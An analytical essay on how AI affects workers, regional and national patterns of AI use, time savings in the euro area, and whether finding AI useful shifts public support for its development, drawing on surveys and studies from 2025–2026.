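An illustrator may charge €300 for a book cover that a publisher could get from AI for €60. If the publisher thinks the two are equally good, she cannot charge much more than €60, even if no illustrator has yet lost a commission. If the AI version falls to €30, her price has to fall too. An illustrator whose style readers recognize can still charge more, because AI does not offer quite the same thing. But illustrators whose work is easier to replace lose income without ever having used AI, so their own experience gives them no reason to welcome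 it.

Entry-level workers are in a similar position when AI takes over the tasks that senior colleagues used to give them. Epoch AI's survey suggests this has begun. Juniors may also lose their colleagues' help. In the CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll, 23% of AI users had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them, but 35% of workers thought junior staff should not be allowed to use AI at all.

The evidence on whether young people are losing jobs to AI is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations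 was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones; this gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and so far it is clearer in employment than in base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and their payroll sample shows larger differences than national surveys do.

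The Danish study gives a further reason for caution. Early-career employment in several exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that even on the least favorable reading of their estimates, chatbot use at these workplaces could explain only about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. AI could still have contributed in ways this comparison would miss. A firm might hire fewer graduates because it expects AI to improve, or because its clients now use AI instead of buying its services. The Danish figures also end eighteen months before the American ones.

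Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, as that year's class entered the job market. The graduates' unemployment rate had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

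This does not necessarily conflict with the payroll data, which track jobs in particular occupations, whereas an unemployment rate counts people who have no job of any kind. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop doesn't appear in the payroll data as a programmer, and she isn't counted as unemployed either. She may blame AI, whether or not it was the reason nobody hired her as a programmer.

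## How use and benefit differ between countries and regions

Where people live affects both which jobs are open to them and whether they can use AI well in a given job. A city full of software firms and government offices would have more AI users than a farming district even if people in each occupation used AI at the same rate in both places. Two accountants with the same tasks may also benefit differently because one has a slow internet connection or a chatbot that writes her language badly.

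### Anthropic's AI Usage Index

Anthropic compares countries and US states with its AI Usage Index, which covers use of its chatbot, Claude:

AI Usage Index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

If a country has 1% of the world's working-age people and 3% of Claude use, its index is 3, meaning that its working-age people use Claude three times as much as the world average. A country with 10% of the people and 2% of the use has an index of 0.2. The average working-age person in the first country therefore uses Claude fifteen times as much as the average in the second. For a US state, the index uses the state's shares of the US working-age population and US Claude use.

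In August 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude use, more than any other country, and India came second. Per working-age person, however, use was highest in Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. The index measures the amount of use rather than the number of users, so a few programmers who work with Claude all day can raise it as much as many people who use it once a week.

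People in richer countries and US states tend to use Claude more. Between countries, 1% higher GDP per person goes with 0.7% more use per person, so a country with twice the income of another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. Between US states, 1% higher GDP per person goes with 1.8% more use. But income predicts use less well for states than for countries, because many states lie far from the trend.

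The District of Columbia has the highest index in the United States, at 3.82, followed by Utah, California and New York. The comparison somewhat overstates Washington's lead, since it is a city and the states include rural areas. Commuters who live in Virginia but use Claude at work in Washington may also raise its figure, because the index divides usage by the number of residents.

### Whether the gaps are closing

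Anthropic (2026) found in its March update that Claude use became more even across US states but slightly less even across countries between August 2025 and February 2026. The top five states' share of population-adjusted use fell from 30% to 24%, while the top twenty countries' share rose from 45% to 48%.

AI use per person is converging across states more slowly than it first seemed. In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated that states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years, but by March the estimate was five to nine. An estimate that changes this much with three more months of data is not very reliable. It is also based on the assumption that every state will reach the same use per person, an index of 1. If local industries explain much of the difference, a state with many programmers could stay above 1 for as long as programmers use AI more than farmworkers do.

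Microsoft's figures provide a check that does not depend on Claude, although Microsoft also sells AI. The company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period by adjusting usage data from its own software for differences in devices, internet access and population. In the table, the Global North and Global South are roughly the world's richer and poorer countries. The figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the following quarter, from a Chinese news report by IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

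| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South has grown by two percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Use grew by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South, which started from a lower base. Neither Microsoft's data nor Anthropic's shows poorer countries catching up.

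Microsoft's ranking also shows that use is only loosely related to income. The United Arab Emirates led in the first quarter of 2026, at 70.1%. The United States, where many leading AI companies are based, ranked 21st in the second quarter, at 33.0%.

### How much the mix of jobs explains

Anthropic's "best guess" is that differences in Claude use between states come from the make-up of their economies. Compared with other Americans, people in Washington use Claude more often for editing documents and searching for information, Californians for coding, and New Yorkers for financial tasks. People in Hawaii, where use is lower, ask for help with tourism at twice the rate of the rest of the country. The January report adds that use tends to be higher in states where the mix of jobs is similar to the mix of work people bring to Claude.

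Economists can estimate how much of a gap in AI use comes from the mix of jobs by calculating how large the gap would be if people in the same kind of job used AI equally often everywhere. The figures below are invented.

| | City | Rural district |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in desk jobs | 60% | 30% |
| Desk workers who use AI | 60% | 45% |
| Hands-on workers who use AI | 20% | 15% |
| All workers who use AI | 44% | 24% |

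If workers in the rural district used AI at the same rate as city workers in the same kind of job, 32% of them would use it. The difference in the mix of jobs therefore explains 12 points of the 20-point gap. The other 8 points arise because rural workers use AI less than city workers who do the same kind of job.

Nobody can do this calculation with Claude's logs, since they rarely include a user's job. But we can use the American survey by Bick and colleagues to put a rough limit on how much occupation can explain. In that survey, 45% of all workers used AI for their job, compared with 87% in the occupation with the highest rate. If every worker in Washington had a job like that one, the city would have about twice as many users per worker as the country, yet its index is almost four. The rest must come from other things, such as heavier use by each person, a local preference for Claude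 over other chatbots, or commuters. Some of the heavier use may also be due to people's jobs. Occupation is thus a likely main cause of the differences between states, but its exact share is unknown.

Occupation may explain more of the difference in AI use between places than between individuals. Among American workers, it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, because habit and taste vary so much from person to person. Those personal differences largely average out across a whole state.

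Differences between the city and the countryside are harder to study. Anthropic reports on countries and states and Microsoft on whole economies, so neither shows how far farming districts lag behind nearby cities. Anthropic's *Economic Index* notes that electricity took some thirty years to spread from cities to farms. AI may reach farms much faster because a chatbot needs only a phone and a signal, while electricity needed new wires to every farmhouse. Even with access, though, farmers may have little work that suits AI.

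### Income, connections and language

Income can raise AI use in several ways at once, which makes its effect hard to isolate. As Anthropic notes, the countries that use Claude most tend to have good internet connections and economies built on knowledge work. They also have customers who can pay. A $20 monthly subscription would take a tenth of the income of someone who earns $200 a month, and well under 1% of a typical American salary. Because chatbots have free versions, price probably limits how much people use AI more than whether they use it. Price would therefore affect Anthropic's index, which measures the amount of use, more than Microsoft's figures, which count anyone who used AI during the period.

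People with good internet access do not necessarily use AI. In a 2025 European Union survey, almost two-thirds of recent internet users in the euro area said they did not use generative AI, according to the Dutch bank ING's *AI monthly* (2026). Their most common reason was that they had no need for it, and cheaper or faster internet would change little for people who gave that reason.

Even among people who are online, AI is less useful to those whose languages it handles poorly. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* argues that AI serves billions of people less accurately because there is little online text in the languages of low- and middle-income countries. A nurse who has to ask in English, or who gets a clumsy answer in her own language, will gain less than a nurse abroad who does the same work without these problems.

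Japan is rich and well connected, yet only 24.7% of its working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 22.5% a quarter earlier. That is below the average for the Global North, so something other than income or internet access must be holding use down. Microsoft partly credits recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. The growth did coincide with those improvements, but models also improved in other ways over the same months, and use rose almost everywhere.

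Legal availability also affects measured use, especially in an index of a single product. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, for example, so a low index there would not show that Chinese workers have little use for AI. Microsoft's measure covers all generative AI products, so it avoids some of this problem.

### Hours saved in the euro area

Usage figures do not measure whether anyone benefits. The best European evidence on benefits comes from the European Central Bank's Consumer Expectations Survey, which questions about 20,000 people a month in eleven euro area countries. Sondermann's *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (2026), published on the bank's blog in August, presents the results, and Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes them in detail. The share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025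 and 52% in 2026. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time.

Only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the ECB economists put the saving across all workers at about 3.8% of hours:

48.8% × 7.7% ≈ 3.8%

This calculation assumes that everyone who saved time saved the median amount. But a small group reported very large savings, which raise the average without changing the median. For example, if three people save 1, 3 and 14 hours, the median is 3 hours and the average is 6. The average saving that workers reported is therefore probably above 3.8%, though they may have overestimated how much time they saved.

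The European figure is well above the 2.2% of hours in the American survey that the St. Louis Fed publishes. The gap does not show that AI helps Europeans more, because the American survey cannot capture the largest savings and the two surveys define AI and its users differently.

The pattern within the euro area resembles the American one. Managers were among the most frequent adopters and reported the greatest time savings. People who used AI to write or fix code saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used it this way. Writing, editing and looking things up were far more common uses but saved much less time. Education was more closely related to whether workers adopted AI than to how often they used it afterward. Adoption was 61% among highly educated workers and 37% among those with less education, but users in every group used AI 2.5 to 2.9 days a week.

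About a third of non-users, or roughly one in six of all workers, said AI was irrelevant to their current tasks. Others preferred their usual methods, doubted that AI was accurate, or had no access to it through their employer. About half of workers said better training and a clearer idea of what AI is good for would encourage them to use it. Those who said AI was irrelevant would need different tasks, or a different kind of AI, before training could help them much.

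The ECB followed up in November with *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026). *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that 44% of workers used AI at least weekly in August and around 18% daily. Among users surveyed in June, 56% said they completed more work and 47% said the quality was better. Those who produced no more than before most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting what the AI had written.

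### Why users in poorer countries say AI can do more of their work

Workers in poorer countries use AI less on average, but those who do use it think it can do more of their job. In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". The average share was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries. Exposure scores would suggest the opposite, because they tend to be higher in rich economies.

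Anthropic suggests that AI may replace more of the daily work of people in lower-income countries. People with the same job title can do quite different work. A bookkeeper in a poorer country may spend her day copying figures from paper receipts, while one in a richer country has software for that and mostly handles unusual cases and anxious clients. AI could do more of the first bookkeeper's job. Anthropic also cites the International Monetary Fund's observation that workers in lower-income countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that let AI assist people instead of replacing them. People in countries with low Claude use also hand over whole tasks to Claude more often, even when the mix of tasks is the same.

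Countries may also differ in who uses AI. Anthropic notes that early adopters, who often have technical and valuable uses for AI, still dominate in poorer countries. Coding makes up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. This mix can affect survey averages. If programmers everywhere say that AI can do 60% of their work and everyone else says 40%, the average is 46% in a rich country where programmers are 30% of respondents, and 56% in a poor country where they are 80%. The averages differ by 10 points even though AI does as much for each kind of worker in both countries.

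Experience could have a similar effect. In the same survey, people with at least 15 years of work experience put AI's share about 10 points lower than people in their first year did. If Claude users in poorer countries tend to be younger, the difference in experience would account for part of the gap between countries.

The frequent delegation in poorer countries fits both explanations, since enthusiasts delegate more and easily replaced tasks are easier to delegate. A better test would be to compare people with the same occupation and experience and see how much of the gap remains. Selection almost certainly plays some part, because few people in these countries use AI and those few are unlikely to be typical. The average worker in a poorer country has probably never used Claude, so the survey is a poor guide to how useful AI would be to them.

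How people receive AI will depend partly on which explanation is right. If AI can replace more of the work in poorer countries, it is both useful to employers there and a greater threat to workers, and respondents in those countries did report more fear of job losses. If the gap comes from selection, most workers there have not yet experienced either the help or the threat.

### Benefits outside office work

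AI can also reach people who never use it, through a clinic or a school. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes two cases from African health services. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to write its situation report in under an hour, a task that had previously taken up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

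The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is looking into the difference. Some of the women may not have been due yet, and others may have given birth at clinics outside the program.

These are a company's accounts of its own product, with no comparison group, and the measured gains are time that officials and health staff saved on paperwork. Patients would benefit only if the faster report or the dashboard led to better care, for example by helping a clinic stock enough antibiotics before the next pneumonia season. A randomized trial could test this by giving the dashboards to some clinics first and comparing their patients' health with that of patients elsewhere. Even if the patients did better, a mother whose child got antibiotics in time would have no reason to connect the treatment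 with AI.

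## Whether finding AI useful makes people support its development

In the United States, opinion of AI has worsened as more people have begun using it, which suggests that benefiting from AI is not enough to make people support it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. But the share who had ever used ChatGPT, measured with an unchanged question, also rose, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

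Since 2021, Pew has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026, when the shares were 52% and 9%. The 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may explain a little of the change. Most of the rise in concern had happened by June 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

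The ratio depends heavily on the choice of answers. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. The table gives, in order, the results from Pew, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Question | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
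| Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% |
| Will AI's impact on the country over ten years be positive or negative? | 18% | 39% |
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% | 55% |
| Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | 57% |

Unfavorable answers outnumber favorable ones in every row, but the ratio falls from nearly six to one in the first row to less than one and a half to one in the last. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer, while almost everyone in the ABC News poll gave a favorable or unfavorable answer. Many Americans therefore have mixed feelings about AI and will call it good or bad only if they have to.

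Two other surveys show AI use rising without a rise in approval. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in mid-2026. Confidence in AI stayed at 46%, and the share who felt angry about it rose from 19% to 30%. The sample came from opt-in online panels, so the levels are less reliable than Pew's. In Switzerland, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys of 1,514 people before ChatGPT's release and 1,488 people after it, and found that acceptance of AI had fallen.

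These trends are strong evidence that wider use is not enough to make AI popular. Using AI may still affect people's opinion of it, because the news about AI changed over the same years. Suppose a third of a hypothetical public uses AI, and 34% of users and 18% of non-users view it positively. Overall approval is about 23%. A few years later, half the public uses it, but bad news has cut approval by ten points in each group, to 24% and 8%. Overall approval is now 16%, but it would have been about 13% without the growth in use. Using AI could therefore improve individual users' opinions of it even while overall approval falls.

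### Good for me, bad for society

More Americans said AI was good for them personally (50%) than said it was good for society (42%) in an ABC News poll in October 2026. So at least 8% think it is good for them but not for society, and the share could be much larger if some people think it is good for society but not for them. People with strong views were mostly negative on both questions. For example, 15% said AI was extremely bad for them, while 3% said it was extremely good.

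Gottfried and colleagues found the same difference when they asked about the next twenty years. About 23% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on them and 31% a negative one. For society, the figures were 16% and 40%.

The same survey shows that many people find AI useful without concluding that its development is a good thing. Thirty percent of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, but only 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society. Even if everyone in the second group were also in the first, nearly half of the people who feel more productive would still not expect society to benefit. Some of them presumably expect equal good and bad effects, so they are not all opponents.

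People don't always judge AI's personal benefits favorably either. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September 2026 that more Americans expected AI to do harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. People may think of their work when a pollster asks whether AI is good for them, but of scams or fake videos when the question mentions daily life.

Political loyalty also seems to affect whether people think they benefit from AI. In the ABC News poll, 57% of Republicans said AI was good for them, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that similar shares of Republicans (34%) and Democrats (33%) had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. The more likely explanation seems to be that some people decide what they think of AI first and then describe its effect on them accordingly,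 though Democrats may instead get less out of the same amount of use.

Rutgers researchers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Personal experience does not easily explain this reversal, since it is hard to think of a change at work that would have made AI more useful to Republicans and less useful to Democrats within two years.

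### Why young adults use AI and distrust it

Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, and they think worse of it. In the Annenberg survey, 85% of adults under 30 had used AI in the past month, compared with 66% of people aged 65 and over. But in an ABC News poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Age groups differ in their views of AI partly because older people are less sure what to think. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Almost the same shares expected it to help (14% and 15%), but the oldest group was much more likely to answer "not sure" (21% against 8%). Uncertainty explains less of the difference between the youngest adults and those aged 30 to 49, who were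 more positive about AI's effect on society and on themselves.

Younger and older adults disagree most about the harms from AI that everyone would share. In the Annenberg surveys, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was almost as wide for household utility bills (53% against 25%) but narrower for jobs (69% against 50%). CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses. It is therefore uncertain whether fear for their careers explains young people's distrust. The Annenberg sample included only about 200 people under 30, so each figure for that group could be off by about nine points.

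People can also use AI while disapproving of it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an American liberal arts college described in their own words what had led them to try AI or hesitate. Even among those whose comments were negative, 83–92% had used it at some point, and 69–85% had used it for academic work during the semester. Students with positive views used it only slightly more. Fewer than half of the respondents answered this optional question, and students at one college may not be representative of their generation.

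A student may use AI because her classmates do and she doesn't want to fall behind. Workers may have even less choice, since nearly a third of employed Americans told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI. A worker who has to use AI may find it useful and still resent it.

None of this shows that using AI makes young people dislike it. Young people differ from older people in many other ways, and young users may well be more positive about AI than young non-users.

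### Self-interest and concern for society

Political scientists distinguish opinions based on self-interest from "sociotropic" ones, which depend on how people think a policy affects society as a whole. Much of the research behind this distinction is about trade. If opinion followed self-interest, workers whose factories export their products would favor free trade, and workers whose factories compete with imports would oppose it. In 2009, Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz found that Americans' views on trade depended less on their own economic position than on whether they thought trade was good for the national economy.

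Applied to AI, the idea can be written as a simple weighted average:

support = w × effect on me + (1 − w) × effect on society

Here w is the weight a person gives to her own interests, between 0 and 1. Suppose a programmer rates AI's effect on her at +3 and its effect on society at −2. If she weighs the two equally (w = 0.5), her support is +0.5, so she is mildly in favor. If w is 0.2, her support is −1.0, so she opposes AI. She would come to support it if her rating of its effect on her rose from +3 to above +8, or if her rating of its effect on society rose from −2 to above −0.75.

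Self-interest and concern for society are hard to separate. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) note in *Rage Against the Machine?* that mass unemployment also harms people who keep their jobs, for example if it leads to more crime. A well-paid worker might therefore worry about other people's jobs partly for her own sake. People may also judge society by their own experience, as when an office worker whose job has become easier assumes that everyone else's has too.

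Experience with AI may bring people's expectations for themselves closer to their expectations for workers in general. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) analyzed a Pew survey of employed Americans from December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over twenty years, but only 40% expected one on themselves. People who expected a major impact on workers in general were more likely than others to expect one on themselves, by about 40 percentage points among light users of AI and about 50 among heavy users.

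Ford concludes that using AI makes people take the risk to themselves more seriously. The data don't fully support this, because Pew asked whether the impact would be major, not whether it would be bad. A heavy user who expects AI to transform her job may be looking forward to it. The survey also took place less than three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so most of the AI that people were using several times a day must have been something other than ChatGPT.

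### Users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports results separately for people who had not used AI in the past month, light users (up to a few times) and heavy users (many times or almost every day). The table shows what each group expected over the next ten years. The row on medical research comes from the survey of February and March 2026, and the other rows come from June and July.

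| Expectation | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users of AI are three times as likely as non-users to expect it to be good for the country. They are much more hopeful about medicine and education, but roughly as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. This shared pessimism may be why heavy users are nearly as likely as non-users to oppose a data center in their area.

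Demographic differences don't fully explain why people who use AI are more optimistic about it. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a Pew survey from August 2024 to compare users of generative AI with non-users of the same age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology. The users' odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's impact were about 1.7 times as high. Rafe and Das stress that using AI may make people optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to use it.

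Even without knowing which is true, we can calculate the most that wider use could raise approval. In the invented public from earlier, half the people use AI, and 24% of users and 8% of non-users are positive about it, so overall approval is 16%. If everyone started using AI and the newcomers became as positive as existing users, approval would rise to 24%. That is an upper limit because it assumes that use causes the whole difference between users and non-users. If use causes only half of it, the newcomers' approval would rise from 8% to 16%, and overall approval would reach 20%.

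The same calculation with the Annenberg figures gives a similar answer. If every American became a heavy user and adopted the views heavy users hold now, the share expecting AI to be good for the country would rise from 18% to 29%, and the share expecting it to be bad would fall from 39% to also 29%. Approval could rise further only if AI became more useful to the people who already use it, or if something other than use changed their minds.

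Changes in who counts as a heavy user can also affect these comparisons. Between the two Annenberg surveys, heavy users fell from 38% to 34% of the public, while the share of them who were positive rose from 23% to 29%. Given the size of the groups, that rise could be chance. It could also have happened without anyone changing their mind, if less enthusiastic users cut back and no longer counted as heavy users.

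The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, which would allow a better test. If people who started using AI more between the surveys also became more positive, prior enthusiasm would be a less likely explanation. The center's topline report does not include this comparison, and the four months between the surveys may be too short for views to change much.

### Whether using AI changes people's minds

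The best evidence that using AI improves people's opinion of it comes from the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts, and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They randomly chose 504 people to do the tasks with ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it. Everyone then answered questions about AI and government policy.

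People who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. Because the assignment was random, prior enthusiasm cannot explain these differences. On average, those who had used ChatGPT were no more worried about losing their jobs.

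They also supported government help with retraining more strongly and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think that people who expected to gain from AI became more aware that others might lose. If they are right, experiencing AI's benefits can increase support both for the technology and for protecting people from its effects. A government would be wrong to assume that satisfied users oppose intervention.

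The experiment has several limits. It measured opinions right after the tasks, so it does not show whether the effect lasted. The tasks also suited ChatGPT well, so it does not show whether a frustrating experience with AI would have had the opposite effect. The participants already had accounts, although 23% said they never used them. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) acknowledges that people may also feel more at risk now that AI is more powerful and more companies use it.

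The effect was much smaller than the 20-point gap between heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg survey. The surveys used different questions in different countries, and months of use could have more influence than half an hour. Still, enthusiasm before use very likely explains part of the American gap.

Benefiting from one use of AI may not change how people feel about other uses. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI every day for four weeks about either personal matters or other subjects. Among those who discussed personal matters, the share who would choose AI to talk to about such matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those who discussed other subjects, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. Daily conversation made people more willing to confide in AI only when those conversations were about personal matters. Supporting AI's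 development has much less to do with using a helpful chatbot than confiding in one does, so finding AI useful may not increase that support either.

Opinion within an occupation can change a lot. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters for two years, during which image generators became far more capable. Their average rating of AI in creative work rose from 1.20 in 2022 to 5.07 in 2023 and 8.07 in 2024. As they grew more familiar with the tools, they worried less about competition and creative loss. This is consistent with usefulness leading to acceptance, even in a profession with good reason to feel threatened. But the painters were rating AI as a tool for their own work, and they could welcome it there while still objecting to the companies that train it on other people's pictures.

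People can come to rely more on AI without feeling more positive about it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. AI may have become ordinary to them, something they depend on without strong feelings, like electricity. If so, wider use would eventually reduce opposition without creating much active support, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

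None of these studies tests the whole link between finding AI useful and supporting its development. Haslberger and colleagues show that a short, helpful experience with AI can improve people's opinion of it, but not that a worker who saves two hours a week becomes and remains more supportive of AI development. To find out, researchers would have to survey a representative group of workers repeatedly, from before AI helped them until well afterward, about both the benefit and their support. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

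### Differences between occupations and countries

If personal benefit strongly affected people's views on AI policy, programmers and managers should hold different views from cleaners and care workers. Few surveys report political opinions about AI by occupation. The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. It found no significant link between occupation and support for regulating AI, after accounting for age, education, income and attitudes to AI.

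That is evidence against a strong effect of self-interest, though not conclusive. People can support both regulation and development, and a programmer who loves AI may want rules for it so that it has a future. Comparing people with the same view of AI's risks could also hide an effect of occupation, if the people AI helps most see less risk in it because it helps them.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal combined an aim (safety or innovation), a rule-maker (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international). These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation,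 about four times the gap for either of the other features.

Two results suggest that self-interest plays some part. People who felt that AI would affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, which fits the researchers' prediction that people who expected to lose from AI would be more cautious than those who expected to gain. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job also gave safety less priority over innovation than others did. These are the kinds of workers who tend to save the most time with AI. But well-off people may simply feel better able to cope with its effects, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of occupation from that of income.

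The differences between countries fit less well with the idea that people support AI because they have benefited from it. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. Microsoft estimates that working-age people in the Global South are little more than half as likely to use AI as those in the Global North. People in several countries where fewer have used AI therefore seem more willing to put innovation first.

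Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India are more hopeful that technology will bring economic growth. On this view, support depends on what people expect AI to do for their country, much as opinions on trade do, and even someone who has never used a chatbot can have such expectations. A family that has grown much richer over decades of rapid industrial growth may have good reason to expect the next technology to help as well. Someone in a rich country where wages have stagnated may expect the technology's owners to keep the gains.

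A preference for innovation can coexist with support for regulation. China was also among the countries with the strongest support for regulating AI, and respondents in all seven countries agreed, on average, that AI needs regulation.

The comparison with national rates of use also has a weakness. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. In India or South Africa, people who take surveys online probably have better internet connections than most people there and are more likely to use AI. Some of them may favor innovation because AI already helps them. Comparing users with non-users within each country would show whether people who haven't yet benefited from AI are also optimistic.

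## How the public grants or refuses consent in practice

Companies decide whether to train new AI models, and no government puts the decision to a vote. People who object have to contest related matters, such as the land and electricity a model needs or the laws that govern its use.

AI models run in data centers, and a company building one usually needs a local council or planning board to approve the site. In many parts of the United States, residents can also collect signatures to put the question on the ballot. Legislatures can regulate both the buildings and the technology itself, for example by requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. Voters choose the legislators, but candidates also have positions on taxes, health care and war, so an election result is poor evidence of what people think about AI.

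Workers can sometimes bargain over AI. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI. Few workers have that much bargaining power, and someone without a union may have to change jobs to refuse AI that their employer requires.

Declining to use a product is a weaker form of refusal, because a customer who cancels her chatbot subscription still can't stop her bank from using AI. It is also hard to tell refusal from lack of interest. Many workers in the euro area, for example, ignore AI because it is irrelevant to their tasks, not in protest.

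The clearest refusals so far have come through permits and ballot measures, and most of them concern data centers.

### Why people oppose data centers

The burdens of a data center fall mainly on the people who live near it. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worry about the water, electricity and land that data centers use, and about noise from their cooling systems and generators. The benefits go to AI users and investors, most of whom live elsewhere.

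Residents who use AI themselves can still have good reason to vote against a data center. Suppose a woman values a chatbot at $20 a month, and her power bill would rise by $10 a month if her town accepted a data center. She would be better off accepting it if the chatbot depended on that building. But the company can build in another town if hers refuses, and her chatbot will work just as well, so voting no saves her $10 a month. People in the next town can reason the same way, so every town could refuse even if everyone valued AI at more than it cost them.

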